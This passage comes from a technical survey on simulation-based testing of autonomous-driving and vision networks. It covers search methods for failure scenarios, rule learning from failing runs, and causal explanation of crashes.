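Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used the same simulator but changed where NSGA-II searches. The test scenarios for their braking system had nine parameters, four for the road and weather and five for the initial positions and movements of the car and the pedestrian. A run counted as a failure if the system detected a pedestrian in front of the car with more than 50% certainty and the car still hit the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h.

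In one search, 21% of the first 1,200 scenarios failed. The algorithm then built a *decision tree*, which splits the scenarios by one parameter at a time to separate failures from passes. One branch contained 230 scenarios, of which 69% failed. All 230 had curved roads with a radius of 10 to 40 metres and pedestrians who moved at 7.2 km/h or faster within a certain range of directions. The algorithm then ran NSGA-II for five generations inside each branch where most scenarios failed, and built a new tree from all the scenarios run so far. It repeated this cycle five to seven times in 24 hours.

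The trees require no extra simulations, and over 15 searches this version found 731 distinct failures, compared with 411 for NSGA-II alone. Part of the gain comes from concentrating the search where most runs fail. The average failure region shrank from 17.2% of the parameter space in the first trees to 3.5% in the last. This narrowing helps engineers describe the regions precisely, but if the early trees miss a region, the search is unlikely to return to it.

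### Searching around near misses

Many runs in a search end without a failure, and most methods use little from them except a score. Foresee, the tool presented in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, December 2025), reuses these runs. It searches a passing run for moments when another vehicle or a pedestrian nearly got in the car's way. It ranks these moments by risk, restarts the simulation a few seconds before each one and changes the nearest road user, either by swapping the vehicle for another model, which may be faster, or by changing its steering angle.

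Naziri and Stocco tested two driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, on 120 routes in CARLA. They removed the routes on which a system already crashed, which left 103 for InterFuser and 111 for Transfuser. In the most productive configuration for InterFuser, they took up to four risky moments per route, cut a 10-second clip around each and ran four altered versions of every clip. For comparison, they chose moments at random and with SelfOracle, a failure predictor that flags camera images unlike those in its training data. The experiment took 34,416 short simulations across all configurations. The table shows the number of collisions in the 10-second configuration, averaged over three repetitions.

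| Driving system | Random | SelfOracle | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 32.7 | 65.0 | 93.7 |
| Transfuser | 20.7 | 23.3 | 28.3 |

Across both systems, Foresee found 129% more collisions than random choice, but nearly all of the gain comes from InterFuser. On Transfuser, the difference was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. To see how many collisions there were to find, Naziri and Stocco also tried a clip around every second of every InterFuser run, which took 66.5 hours and produced 233 collisions. Foresee found 40% as many in 6.4 hours, so it is useful for finding some failures quickly but not for finding all of them.

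Near misses are also an imprecise guide to crashes. Naziri and Stocco trained a classifier that used time to collision, distance and relative speed to predict which close encounters would end in a crash. Only 12% to 41% of the encounters it flagged ended in one, depending on the scenario.

About three quarters of Foresee's collisions were side collisions with other vehicles. The method may have caused some of these, because Foresee draws the new steering angle at random from the full range the simulator accepts, and a vehicle that swerves into the tested car will hit its side. Foresee checks that vehicles don't overlap at the start of a clip, but this doesn't show that the tested car could have avoided the crash. A filter like the safe-distance rule in *Dynasto* would make the count more informative.

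### Other road users that react

In the searches described so far, other road users follow instructions set before the run begins. *Reinforcement learning* can train one of them as an adversary that reacts to the tested car. At each step, the adversary observes the traffic, takes an action and receives a reward. Over many runs, it learns which actions lead to the most reward.

In *adaptive stress testing*, the actions are disturbances in the simulator, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's deviation from a normal path. An early application was to aircraft collision avoidance systems. The reward usually penalises less probable disturbances more, which steers the search towards likely failures. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution, a disturbance of x standard deviations receives a penalty of x²/2. Five disturbances of one standard deviation each then receive a total penalty of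 2.5, while a single disturbance of five standard deviations receives 12.5. The first sequence is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more probable, so it earns a higher reward if both end in a crash. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) extends reinforcement learning to several requirements at once.

An adversary that earns a reward for any crash can learn to ram the tested car. In *Dynasto*, published in March 2026, Humeniuk and colleagues prevent this by building their validity rules into the reward. At every step when the two cars are closer than the safe distance, the adversary earns a small reward that grows as the gap shrinks. It also earns a 30-point bonus for a valid crash, but for an invalid one it loses 0.2 points for each metre by which it was too close when it began its manoeuvre.

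Dynasto has two stages and a total limit of 4,000 runs. The first 3,000 runs train the adversary from a narrow range of starting positions, with both cars at 25 m/s. In the remaining 1,000, a genetic algorithm replays the adversary's recorded actions from other positions, lanes and headings, and at speeds between 20 and 29 m/s. Because the adversary no longer reacts to the tested car during these replays, although the tested car still reacts to it, the second stage can only find new starting conditions for attacks that have already worked.

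Humeniuk and colleagues repeated the experiment at least ten times on each of two driving controllers. Dynasto found roughly 60% to 70% more valid failures than the same kind of adversary did when the whole budget went to training. The reward also made a large difference. An earlier adversary that could react but was rewarded for any crash, valid or not, found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm that fixed the adversary's actions in advance.

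The roughly 200 distinct failures per controller fell into about 12 patterns. When Humeniuk and colleagues replaced the genetic algorithm in the second stage with random sampling, they found fewer failures but not significantly fewer patterns.

Both controllers had learned to drive by reinforcement learning, with rewards for driving fast, avoiding collisions and keeping right. Such a controller is an obvious target for an adversary because it has practised only with the traffic in its training. One of the two had trained with a single ordinary simulated driver and the other with four defensive ones, so neither had learned to deal with a driver trying to cause a crash. The controllers changed lanes into a car beside them, for example, or failed to brake when the car ahead slowed down. Engineers testing such a controller may also have a record of its crashes during training, which they can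 use as starting points for a search.

The evidence on these controllers is narrow. They trained for only 8,000 steps in HighwayEnv, a two-dimensional simulator. Because they received the exact positions and speeds of both cars instead of camera images, the experiment tests their decisions but cannot reveal a triggering condition such as glare.

### Choosing a method

The first step is to work out how many runs fit in the available time. In a day, one simulator completes 1,200 runs at 1.2 minutes each, or 192 at 7.5 minutes each. Cheng and colleagues found that throughput grows almost in proportion to the number of simulators running in parallel, so eight simulators would complete about 1,500 of the 7.5-minute runs in a day. Random sampling and NSGA-II benefit fully from parallel simulators because they can simulate many scenarios at the same time.

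| Situation | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| Runs take seconds, or failures are common | Random or space-filling sampling |
| At most a few hundred runs and about ten parameters | Bayesian optimisation |
| Slow runs and several requirements | Evolutionary search with surrogate models, as in SAMOTA |
| A thousand runs or more, to map failure regions | NSGA-II with decision trees |
| Many passed runs already available | Search around near misses, as in Foresee |
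| Failures that depend on how others react | Trained adversary, then a search over starting conditions, as in Dynasto |

These are rules of thumb. The experiments behind them used different driving systems, simulators and definitions of failure, so their percentages cannot be used to rank the methods.

How to search depends on the goal as well as the budget. One failure is enough to show that a system violates a requirement, so a search for that purpose can use a single fitness function and stop at the first violation. Describing a failure region requires many failures from that region and passing tests from near its boundary. Finding different kinds of failure requires separate objectives for separate requirements, several independent searches and a way to remove near-duplicates. Engineers with this last goal should count failure patterns rather than individual failures, because 200 failures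 can fall into only 12 patterns.

A small space-filling sample is a sensible start when there are many parameters. It may show that some parameters hardly affect the score. Engineers can then hold those constant in the main search, as long as they vary them later in case some matter only in combination.

Crash records can supply conditions that a scenario leaves out. For example, a standard test in which one car approaches another from behind varies only the two cars' speeds, although roadworks make failures more likely. Parashar and Fan use a language model to turn crash reports from the US road safety regulator into simulated scenarios with different roads and manoeuvres. Engineers can then run any of these searches on each scenario's numerical parameters.

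### Signs of a stalled search

The usual sign that a search can stop is that its best scores are no longer improving. In the experiment by Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, the quality of the results hardly changed between hour 22 and hour 24. A plateau like this may mean that the search has found the worst scenarios its parameters allow, or that it has reached a *local optimum*, a scenario that no small change makes worse even though much worse ones exist elsewhere. Engineers can repeat the search from different random starting points to tell the two apart. If the repetitions end with clearly different scores, at least some of them reached only local optima. If they all end with the same scores, the plateau is more likely to be a real limit, although other failure regions may still exist.

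Scores that are flat from the start of a search suggest a problem with the fitness function. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues record an impact speed of −1 for every run without a collision, so this score alone cannot guide the search before the first collision. Their other objectives, including the distance between the pedestrian and the camera's field of view, provide that guidance.

A search can also lose variety, with each new scenario nearly copying an old one. Larger mutations or a batch of new random scenarios can restart the search. If a search uses surrogate models and the predicted score keeps improving while the simulated score does not, the models are wrong in the area being searched. The remedy is to simulate more of the scenarios on which the models disagree.

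Plotting the number of failures against the number of runs, for both guided search and random sampling, also shows whether the guidance helps. If the two curves rise together, the guidance is adding nothing. If the search has run for only a few generations, as with MOSA and FITEST, it has probably not had time to work. It then needs faster runs or more time before anyone changes the algorithm.

Sometimes the search works but the runs are labelled wrongly. In early results from Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, curved roads did not show up as dangerous, although pedestrians come into the camera's view late on a bend. This happened because an error in the braking system's estimate of the time to collision had caused some crashes to be labelled as safe runs.

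## Turning failing runs into conditions and causes

A finished search produces a table in which each row records one run's parameter values and verdict. Engineers want to extract a short condition from it, such as "fails when the head turns more than 50 degrees", which they can compare with the operational design domain and use to generate more failures. Such a readable condition on simulator parameters is an *unsafe rule*. An algorithm can learn one from the table, but showing that the condition causes the failures requires further simulation.

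### From a table of runs to a rule

The eight pedestrian scenarios from the evolutionary search are enough to show how a decision tree chooses its splits. As before, a sun below 10 degrees delays braking, and a collision counts as a failure.

| Scenario | Speed | Distance | Sun | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 m/s | 25 m | 40° | Pass |
| B | 12 m/s | 20 m | 5° | Fail |
| C | 10 m/s | 12 m | 30° | Fail |
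| D | 13 m/s | 28 m | 20° | Pass |
| E | 14 m/s | 25 m | 5° | Fail |
| F | 12 m/s | 20 m | 40° | Pass |
| G | 13 m/s | 28 m | 5° | Pass |
| H | 12 m/s | 17 m | 20° | Fail |

The algorithm tries every threshold on every parameter and keeps the one that best separates failures from passes. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of failures. Half of the eight runs fail, so their impurity as a group is 0.5. A split at 26.5 metres, halfway between 25 and 28, puts the passing runs D and G on one side, with an impurity of 0. The other six runs include four failures and have an impurity of 0.44. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.33, and no other threshold gives a lower value. Among those six runs, a second split at a sun height of 35 degrees completely separates failures from passes. The tree yields the rule "fails if the pedestrian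 is closer than 26.5 metres and the sun is lower than 35 degrees".

This rule fits all eight runs but mispredicts how the car behaves in some other conditions. For example, it predicts a collision when the car drives at 14 m/s towards a pedestrian 25 metres ahead with the sun at 20 degrees, but the car stops 1.7 metres short of the pedestrian. The algorithm put the sun threshold at 35 degrees instead of 10 because the runs included a failure at 30 degrees, a pass at 40 and nothing in between.

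Two more runs at 14 m/s and 25 metres, one with the sun at 9 degrees and the other at 11, would help a great deal, while extra runs with the sun at 80 degrees would not help. The car crashes in one of the pair and stops in the other, so the boundary must lie between 9 and 11 degrees. Speed and distance are the same in both, so the algorithm cannot attribute the difference to them. It would also have to treat C and H, where the pedestrian was simply too close, separately. Fahmy and colleagues look for such pairs on purpose. For each failing image, they run a separate search for an image that has almost the same parameter values but that the network gets right.

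A rule's *support* is the percentage of runs to which its condition applies, and its *accuracy* is the percentage of those runs whose outcome it predicts correctly. The pedestrian rule has a support of 50% and an accuracy of 100%, which shows why engineers should calculate accuracy on runs the algorithm has not used.

The new runs should also be a random sample of the whole parameter space, because a guided search or a search for matched pairs overrepresents failures. Suppose a rule covers 90% of the failures and 10% of the passes. In a table with equal numbers of both, 90% of the runs it covers are failures. But if only 2% of random runs fail, the rule covers an average of 1.8 failures and 9.8 passes per 100 random runs, so only about 16% of the runs it covers are failures.

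### Five rules for a turned head

Decision trees can grow large and may repeat the same conditions in several branches. Fahmy and colleagues instead use PART, an algorithm that produces an ordered list of rules. PART builds a partial decision tree, picks the leaf that covers the most runs and turns the path to that leaf into a rule. It then discards the tree, removes the runs that the rule covers and repeats the process on the rest until none remain. An engineer reads the list from the top and applies the first rule whose condition holds.

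Fahmy and colleagues give an example from a network that classifies which way a person's head points. *Yaw* is how far the head turns sideways and *tilt* is how far it leans towards a shoulder, both in degrees.

| Order | Condition | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yaw above 50.34 | Wrong |
| 2 | Yaw below 13.34 | Correct |
| 3 | Tilt above 60 and yaw above 30 | Wrong |
| 4 | Tilt at most 60 | Correct |
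| 5 | Everything else | Wrong |

The list reduces to one expression. Rule 1 marks all heads with a yaw above 50.34 as failures, and rule 2 marks all heads below 13.34 as safe. The remaining rules therefore apply only to yaws from 13.34 to 50.34. Within this band, rule 3 predicts failure if the tilt is above 60 and the yaw above 30. Rule 4 marks every head with a tilt of at most 60 as safe. What is left for rule 5 is a tilt above 60 with a yaw of at most 30, and it predicts failure there too. Rules 3 and 5 together thus cover every head in the band with a tilt above 60, on both sides of the 30-degree mark. The network is predicted to fail if

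yaw > 50.34, or (yaw ≥ 13.34 and tilt > 60).

The second part needs no upper limit on yaw, because heads beyond 50.34 fail anyway.

The threshold of 30 degrees no longer appears. An engineer who read rule 3 on its own would conclude that strongly tilted heads are safe up to a yaw of 30, when the whole list predicts failures from 13.34. Rule 4 is just as misleading alone, since an upright head with a yaw of 55 is a failure under rule 1. Fahmy and colleagues avoid such mistakes with a program that joins each failure rule to the negation of every rule above it, which gives a longer expression with the same meaning.

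Because the safe images are matched to the failing ones, PART can leave out a condition that both groups share. Suppose that in every failing image the person is looking up by more than 10 degrees. The people in the matched safe images are looking up as well, so this angle does not separate the two groups and PART leaves it out. The rule then appears to hold for people looking straight ahead or down, whom the search never examined. Fahmy and colleagues therefore add to the rule the lowest and highest values, among the failing images, of every parameter that PART has left out. In the example, this adds the condition "looking up by more than 10 degrees". The added condition describes where the search found failures, but it is not evidence that looking up contributes to them or that people who are not looking up are safe.

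### Testing a rule on new images

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, learned rules for SqueezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars. They described four traffic situations in Scenic, a language in which a short program defines a range of scenes, and rendered the scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. For each situation, they generated 950 images for learning the rules and 950 for testing them. They counted an image as a failure if the network's F1 score, which drops with every missed car or false box, was 0.8 or lower.

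Kim and colleagues used decision trees and *anchors*, a method that starts from a single image and looks for a condition under which the outcome almost always stays the same. They then added each failure rule to the Scenic program as a constraint and generated 500 new images. The table shows the best rule for each situation.

| Situation | Failures without the rule | Failures with the rule | What the rule restricts |
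|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts across a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% | Position, distance, car model |
| One car hides another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% | Time, weather, distance |
| Three cars merge, with the sun ahead | 38.3% | 83.4% | Time, weather, heading, colour |
| One car cuts in, another strays over the centre line | 10.4% | 57.3% | Three car models, two cars' colours |

Because the images were new, the increases cannot come from a rule that memorised its training data. The rule for the traffic island is also useful to an engineer. According to this rule, the detector fails when the other car is a particular model and is within 8.84 metres, although one might expect a nearby car to be easier to detect. The rule for the last situation is much less helpful. It specifies three car models and numerical ranges for the green and blue in one car's paint and the red in another's. Failures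 become more than five times as common under this rule, but it is hard to see what those cars have in common or what a developer should change.

The failure rules also had very low *recall* on the test images, meaning that each rule covered only a small share of all failures, and in some cases none. The rules are good for producing more failures of a known kind, but a scene outside a rule may still fail.

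### Failures that belong to the test

A *failure model* is a set of rules meant to predict where a system fails and where it does not. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023), Jodat, Chandar and colleagues built such models for 16 requirements. Fifteen of the requirements apply to five aircraft control models published by Lockheed Martin, and one applies to software that divides a router's bandwidth among video calls and other traffic. None of these systems is a neural network, but the method needs only numerical inputs and a score for each run.

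Good failure models need many labelled runs, so Jodat and colleagues use a surrogate model to label the easy ones. Suppose the surrogate's typical error is 2. If it predicts a safety margin of 8, the true margin is probably between 6 and 10, and the run can be labelled a pass without a simulation. If it predicts −1, the range from −3 to 1 includes both passes and failures, so the run must be simulated. They train seven types of surrogate and always use the one with the smallest current error.

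On random tests, the resulting failure models predicted 83% of outcomes correctly. Their recall was 88% and their *precision* was 72%, meaning that 28% of the tests they predicted would fail actually passed. Models learned from random sampling with the same budget had a recall of 83% and a precision of 57%.

Jodat and colleagues wanted the rules mainly to find *spurious failures*, which occur because the test requires something the system was never meant to do. For example, one requirement was that an autopilot bring the aircraft to the desired altitude within 500 seconds. A rule showed that the autopilot always failed this requirement when, during the first 300 seconds, the pilot's controls pointed the nose down and the throttle was almost closed. According to the aircraft's handbook, to climb, a pilot must open the throttle and must not point the nose down, so these failures don't reveal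 a fault in the autopilot.

To find such cases, they selected rules that had been right every time and compared them with the documentation. According to the handbook, 47 of the 56 autopilot rules described spurious failures. The other nine could describe either real faults or spurious failures. An expert on the router software accepted all seven of its rules, including one that he said he could not have written from his own experience. Under that rule, call quality collapses when three traffic classes together use more than 75% of their combined maximum.

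Engineers can use these rules to improve the constraints on a search, so that it no longer wastes runs on impossible requests. A person still has to judge each rule, because one that is always right may describe either a serious fault or a bad test. Even a spurious failure may call for a safeguard if a pilot could use the same control settings by mistake.

### Limits that depend on the manoeuvre

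A rule can only be as specific as the parameters used to define it. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, June 2026) shows that a single limit can leave out information. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters that plans a path and explains it in words, on 1,996 recorded drives. They applied eight disturbances to the camera images, four of which were random pixel noise with standard deviations of 10, 30, 50 and 70. The noise limit is the highest noise level at which the average error of the planned path stays within 15% of its value on clean images.

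The limit was 50 for all drives together. The table shows the limits for individual manoeuvres, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column covers all eight disturbances and gives the share of cases with a changed model explanation in which the planned path also changed by a very large amount (the top two of six bands).

| Manoeuvre | Drives | Noise limit | Interval | Very large path changes |
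|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 | 10–70 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30–70 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30–70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 50–70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 50–70 | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 50–70 | 8.8% |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that the noise limit depends on how much precision a manoeuvre requires, not on how complex the scene is. A traffic light remains visible through heavy noise, while following a vehicle requires continuous estimates of distance. But a manoeuvre with a higher noise limit can have worse failures. If the model misreads a stop signal, it may drive on instead of stopping, which changes the path far more than a slightly wrong distance does.

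The differences between the limits are less certain than the table's third column suggests. All the intervals overlap, and when Priyadershi and Frtunikj resampled the drives, the limits for stop signals and intersections were 70 in only 56% and 58% of the resamples. Since 70 was the highest level tested, the true limits for four manoeuvres could also be higher. The test was open-loop, so it measured changes in planned paths but not collisions. Still, the results are a good reason to include the manoeuvre among the parameters before learning a rule about noise. Otherwise the algorithm can only find an average limit, which may be too strict for some manoeuvres and too loose for others.

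### Why a condition may not be the cause

The pedestrian rule applies to scenario C, where the car drives at 10 m/s, the pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead and the sun is at 30 degrees. To test whether the low sun contributed to the crash, an engineer can run C again in the simulator with the sun at 40 degrees and everything else unchanged. The car still hits the pedestrian at 4 m/s, so the sun made no difference. The same change prevents the crash in scenario E, so the rule covers crashes with different causes.

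A *counterfactual rerun* repeats a failing run with one element changed. It can separate the effects of parameters that vary together in the original table, which often can't be done from the table alone. Kim and colleagues' best rule for correct detection at the traffic island was "x coordinate at least −198.1", where x is a position on the game's map. A detector has no access to map coordinates, but the camera stood at a fixed point, so the rule was equivalent to a distance of more than 11 metres. An engineer could separate the effects of position and distance by moving both cars to another part of the map while keeping the distance between them the same.

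The cause may also be missing from the table. Grand Theft Auto V placed pedestrians near the camera that were not specified in the Scenic program, and SqueezeDet often mistook them for cars. The game provided no data on these pedestrians, so no rule could include them, and it offered no way to remove them or hold them constant in a rerun. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is why their anchor rules did poorly in the junction scenes.

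Changing one element at a time can also miss real causes. Suppose the car drives at 12 m/s, the pedestrian steps out 17 metres ahead and the sun is at 5 degrees.

| Distance | Sun | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 17 m | 5° | Hits at 9.2 m/s |
| 17 m | 40° | Hits at 3.5 m/s |
| 20 m | 5° | Hits at 6.9 m/s |
| 20 m | 40° | Stops 2 m short |

Raising the sun and also moving the pedestrian back to 20 metres prevents the crash, but neither change does so alone. Someone who tested each change only separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

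### Necessary and sufficient explanations

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied such cases under the name *actual causality*, which concerns the causes of a particular event that has already happened. In a standard example, two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, and one match is enough to burn it down. The fire would still have happened if only one of them had dropped a match, but both are causes. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov et al., 2026) was the first paper to use this theory to explain failures of systems such as self-driving cars. Its test case is a simulated car that has to reach the end of a track without hitting obstacles.

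A *sufficient explanation* is a set of obstacles that reproduces the original crash when they stand alone on an otherwise empty track. A *necessary explanation* works in the other direction. It is a set of obstacles whose removal from the full track prevents the original crash. Both sets must be minimal, so that no smaller set within them does the same job. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, introduced the necessary kind for such failures and illustrate the difference with a crash into obstacle 6:

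- Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation, because the car hits obstacle 6 even if all the others are gone.
- Removing obstacle 3 from the full track does not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also sufficient.
- Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, so these two are a necessary explanation, although they would not cause the crash by themselves.

In the pedestrian example, the scene with the pedestrian at 20 metres and the sun at 40 degrees can take the place of the empty track. Either the low sun or the short distance alone is then sufficient for a crash, and the two together form the only necessary explanation.

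Engineers can use a sufficient explanation to produce more examples of a rare failure, by keeping the obstacles that matter and varying the rest of the scene. A necessary explanation shows what they would have to change to avoid the failure. Obstacle 6 is a trivial answer, because the car hit it and removing it rules out that collision. In their experiments, Yaacov and colleagues therefore kept whichever obstacle the car had hit and looked for an explanation among the others.

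### Finding an explanation with fewer runs

An exhaustive search tries all 2ⁿ sets of n obstacles, which is 64 sets for six obstacles and 32,768 for fifteen. A guided search first estimates each obstacle's *responsibility*, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that includes it. An obstacle whose removal alone prevents the crash has a responsibility of 1. In the pedestrian example, the sun and the distance each have a responsibility of one half because both have to change.

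Elimelech and colleagues estimate each obstacle's responsibility for a crash by removing random groups of obstacles and recording which removals prevent it. They then place the obstacles on an empty track, starting with the most responsible, until the crash happens again. Finally, they try smaller sets of these obstacles to remove any that aren't needed to cause it.

They tested this on 32 crashes in LiteRacer, a simple driving simulator, using the neural controller that comes with it. There were eight crashes for each number of obstacles. The table gives medians, and the guided search includes 200 runs to estimate responsibility.

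| Obstacles | Runs, exhaustive | Runs, guided | Explanation size | Size without the final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 | 3 | 7 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 | 3 | 7.5 |

(The exhaustive search needs fewer than 32,768 runs for fifteen obstacles because it skips those that the car had not observed before it crashed.)

The guided search found explanations as small as the exhaustive search did in every case. It needed fewer runs only in scenes with at least 12 obstacles, because in simpler scenes the 200 preparatory runs alone exceeded the number needed for an exhaustive search. Too little preparation can also make the guided search take more runs than the exhaustive one. This happened with 100 preparatory runs and 15 obstacles, when the guided search needed 1,261 runs in total.

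Yaacov and colleagues ran a larger experiment with necessary explanations. They used the default neural controllers of LiteRacer and of MetaDrive, a more detailed driving simulator, on 15 kinds of track with 15 to 19 obstacles. They collected 100 failures for each kind of track, 1,500 in all. The exhaustive search was a stronger baseline this time because it started with the smallest sets and stopped at the first one that worked. The guided search, with 50 preparatory runs, still needed about 5% to 78% fewer runs, depending on the setting, and the reduction was generally smaller in MetaDrive.

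They also used the necessary explanations to find, for each failure, a similar scene in which the car avoids it. Their method uses a third of its runs to find explanations and the rest to move only the obstacles in them. They compared it with random changes and with DeCaF, an earlier method that learns a model of the system from passing and failing runs. With 400 runs per failure, random changes always found a passing scene in LiteRacer. However, using the explanations led to smaller changes. On the mixed MetaDrive track with 19 obstacles, for instance, the average distance from the original scene was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for DeCaF and 0.29 for random changes. In MetaDrive, the explanations also led to a passing scene more often than either alternative. A small change is more informative for an engineer because it leaves less to compare between the failing scene and the passing one.

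### From removing obstacles to moving them

Responsibility, as defined so far, depends only on how many obstacles must be removed to prevent the crash. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which removing any one of five obstacles prevents a crash. All five therefore have a responsibility of 1, although only three form the sufficient explanation, so ranking obstacles by responsibility helps little in finding those three.

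The new version lets obstacles move and accounts for how far they move. If d is the distance between the original scene and the closest altered scene that avoids the crash by changing a minimal set of obstacles, each obstacle in that set has a responsibility of 1/(1 + d). If a shift of 0.11 is enough to avoid the crash, the responsibility is 0.90, and if it takes a shift of 1.78, the responsibility is 0.36. In the example, the ranking now correctly puts the three obstacles in the explanation first, with scores of 0.55, 0.66 and 0.90, ahead of the other two, which scored 0.36 and 0.38.

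Yaacov, Kelly and their co-workers tested the method with the default neural controllers of LiteRacer and MetaDrive, again on 15 kinds of track with 100 failures each, but with 10 to 14 obstacles. The new ranking consistently led to a sufficient explanation in fewer runs than the old one. Since a crash can have several explanations, they also scored each ranking from 0 to 1 on how early it listed the obstacles from all of the explanations. The new ranking scored higher in 74 of 75 settings and tied in the other. On one winding LiteRacer track with 12 obstacles, the score rose from 0.10 to 0.45.

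The method uses these movements only to rank the obstacles. The explanation consists of obstacles in their original places, so it does not show how far an obstacle could move before the crash would no longer happen. An engineer who needs that limit has to go back to matched pairs and look for it there.

### What a causal claim depends on

A causal explanation can include only the elements that engineers have chosen to vary. Elimelech and colleagues treat the shape of the track as fixed because a track, unlike an obstacle, cannot be absent. If a bend makes the crash possible, the bend is therefore assumed in every explanation but never listed as a cause. They also exclude obstacles that the car had not yet observed, since these cannot have influenced its steering.

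The result also depends on which harmless alternative the engineer chooses. The obvious alternative to an obstacle is empty space, but the sun's angle and the distance to a pedestrian always have some value, so the engineer has to pick a harmless one. In the example with a pedestrian 17 metres ahead, the harmless values were 20 metres and 40 degrees, and both the distance and the sun were causes. If the engineer chooses 30 metres instead, the car stops in time even with the low sun, because it needs only 24 metres. Changing the distance alone is then enough to prevent the crash, so the sun's responsibility drops from one half to zero, although the car and the crash are the same. The new definition of responsibility also requires a measure of how far apart two scenes are, and when scenes differ in both metres and degrees, someone has to decide how many degrees of sun count as much as a metre.

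The result also depends on which crashes count as the same failure. Elimelech and colleagues distinguish crashes by the obstacle that the car hits. In one of their examples, the car crashes into a different obstacle after they remove one, so by their definition the original failure is gone. This definition is sensible for explaining a particular crash, but an engineer who wants a safe car has to check that the altered run ends without any crash.

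A single rerun is also reliable only if the simulation has no randomness, so engineers should first repeat the unchanged scene. If it fails in only seven of ten runs, one pass after a change is weak evidence that the change prevented the failure, and engineers have to compare failure rates over many runs.

The simulator can also change more than the engineer intended. Replacing a car with another model may alter its size, colour and acceleration at once, and removing a parked van reveals whatever stood behind it. A rerun can then show that the changes together made a difference, but not which of them was responsible. Comparing recordings of the original run and the rerun, including the simulator's log of object positions, helps to find such unwanted changes.

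So far, experiments with actual causality have explained crashes only through the placement of obstacles. In LiteRacer, the controller receives an image from a lidar, so the experiments could not have identified glare or a shadow as a cause. The same causal analysis should apply to a lamp or a head angle in a simulated car interior, where each rerun takes a single image instead of a whole drive. The difficulty there is that many of the failures engineers most want to explain occur on real photographs, for which nobody has a list of parameter values.

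## Explaining failures on real images by recreating them in a simulator

A photograph of a driver may show a turned head and a shadow across the face, but it doesn't record the angle of the lamp that cast the shadow. The public face photographs in the experiments of Fahmy and colleagues include measured head angles, but the lighting and many other settings are still unknown. A rule-learning algorithm therefore has no complete table of these values to learn from. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes a related gap in research. Many methods search for groups of inputs on which a network does badly, but few search real-world data for groups that match the concepts safety experts use to define an operational design domain.

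Fahmy and colleagues developed SEDE ("Simulator-based Explanations for DNN failurEs", where DNN means deep neural network) for this problem. SEDE sorts the failing photographs into groups rather than trying to work out the settings behind each one. For each group, it searches for simulated images that the network processes in a similar way. The simulator's settings for these images are known, so an algorithm can learn a rule from them. Engineers then use the rule to generate images for retraining.

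### Grouping photographs by what the network relied on

The first step uses HUDD, an earlier method from *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020). HUDD sorts failing images into *root cause clusters*, groups of images that appear to fail for the same reason. It is based on the assumption that if two images fail for the same reason, the network relied on much the same neurons for both. SEDE depends on the same assumption, and if it is wrong for some cluster, the rule for that cluster will mix several causes.

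To measure how much the network relied on each neuron, HUDD uses *layer-wise relevance propagation*. This technique starts from the network's output and works backwards, dividing the relevance of each neuron among the neurons that fed into it. In a fully connected layer, neuron i receives

Rᵢ = Σₖ [aᵢw⁺ᵢₖ / Σⱼ aⱼw⁺ⱼₖ] × Rₖ,

where k runs over the neurons in the next layer, a is a neuron's activation and w⁺ is the weight of a connection, with negative weights set to zero. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 6 has two inputs, one with activation 2 and weight 1, the other with activation 1 and weight 4. They contributed 2 and 4 to its activation, so they receive 2 and 4 of its relevance.

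The relevance scores of all neurons in a layer form a *heatmap*. Engineers usually look at heatmaps of the pixels, but HUDD also computes them for the layers inside the network, which tend to ignore irrelevant details such as the background. These heatmaps can be large. In AlexNet, the image-classification design behind the head-direction networks, the eighth layer gives 169 × 256 numbers, or 43,264 per image. HUDD rescales them so that the lowest value in that layer across all failing images becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The distance between two images is then the ordinary Euclidean distance between their heatmaps A and B:

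h(A, B) = √ Σ (Aₘₙ − Bₘₙ)².

HUDD starts with every image in a cluster of its own and keeps merging two clusters at a time, choosing the pair whose merger adds least to the variance within clusters. To decide how many clusters to keep, it calculates

W = (1/k) × Σⱼ sⱼ × (nⱼ/n),

where k is the number of clusters, sⱼ is the average distance between pairs of images in cluster j, and nⱼ/n is that cluster's share of all failing images. W falls as the number of clusters grows, and HUDD stops at the point beyond which it hardly falls any further. It repeats the procedure for every layer and keeps the layer with the lowest W.

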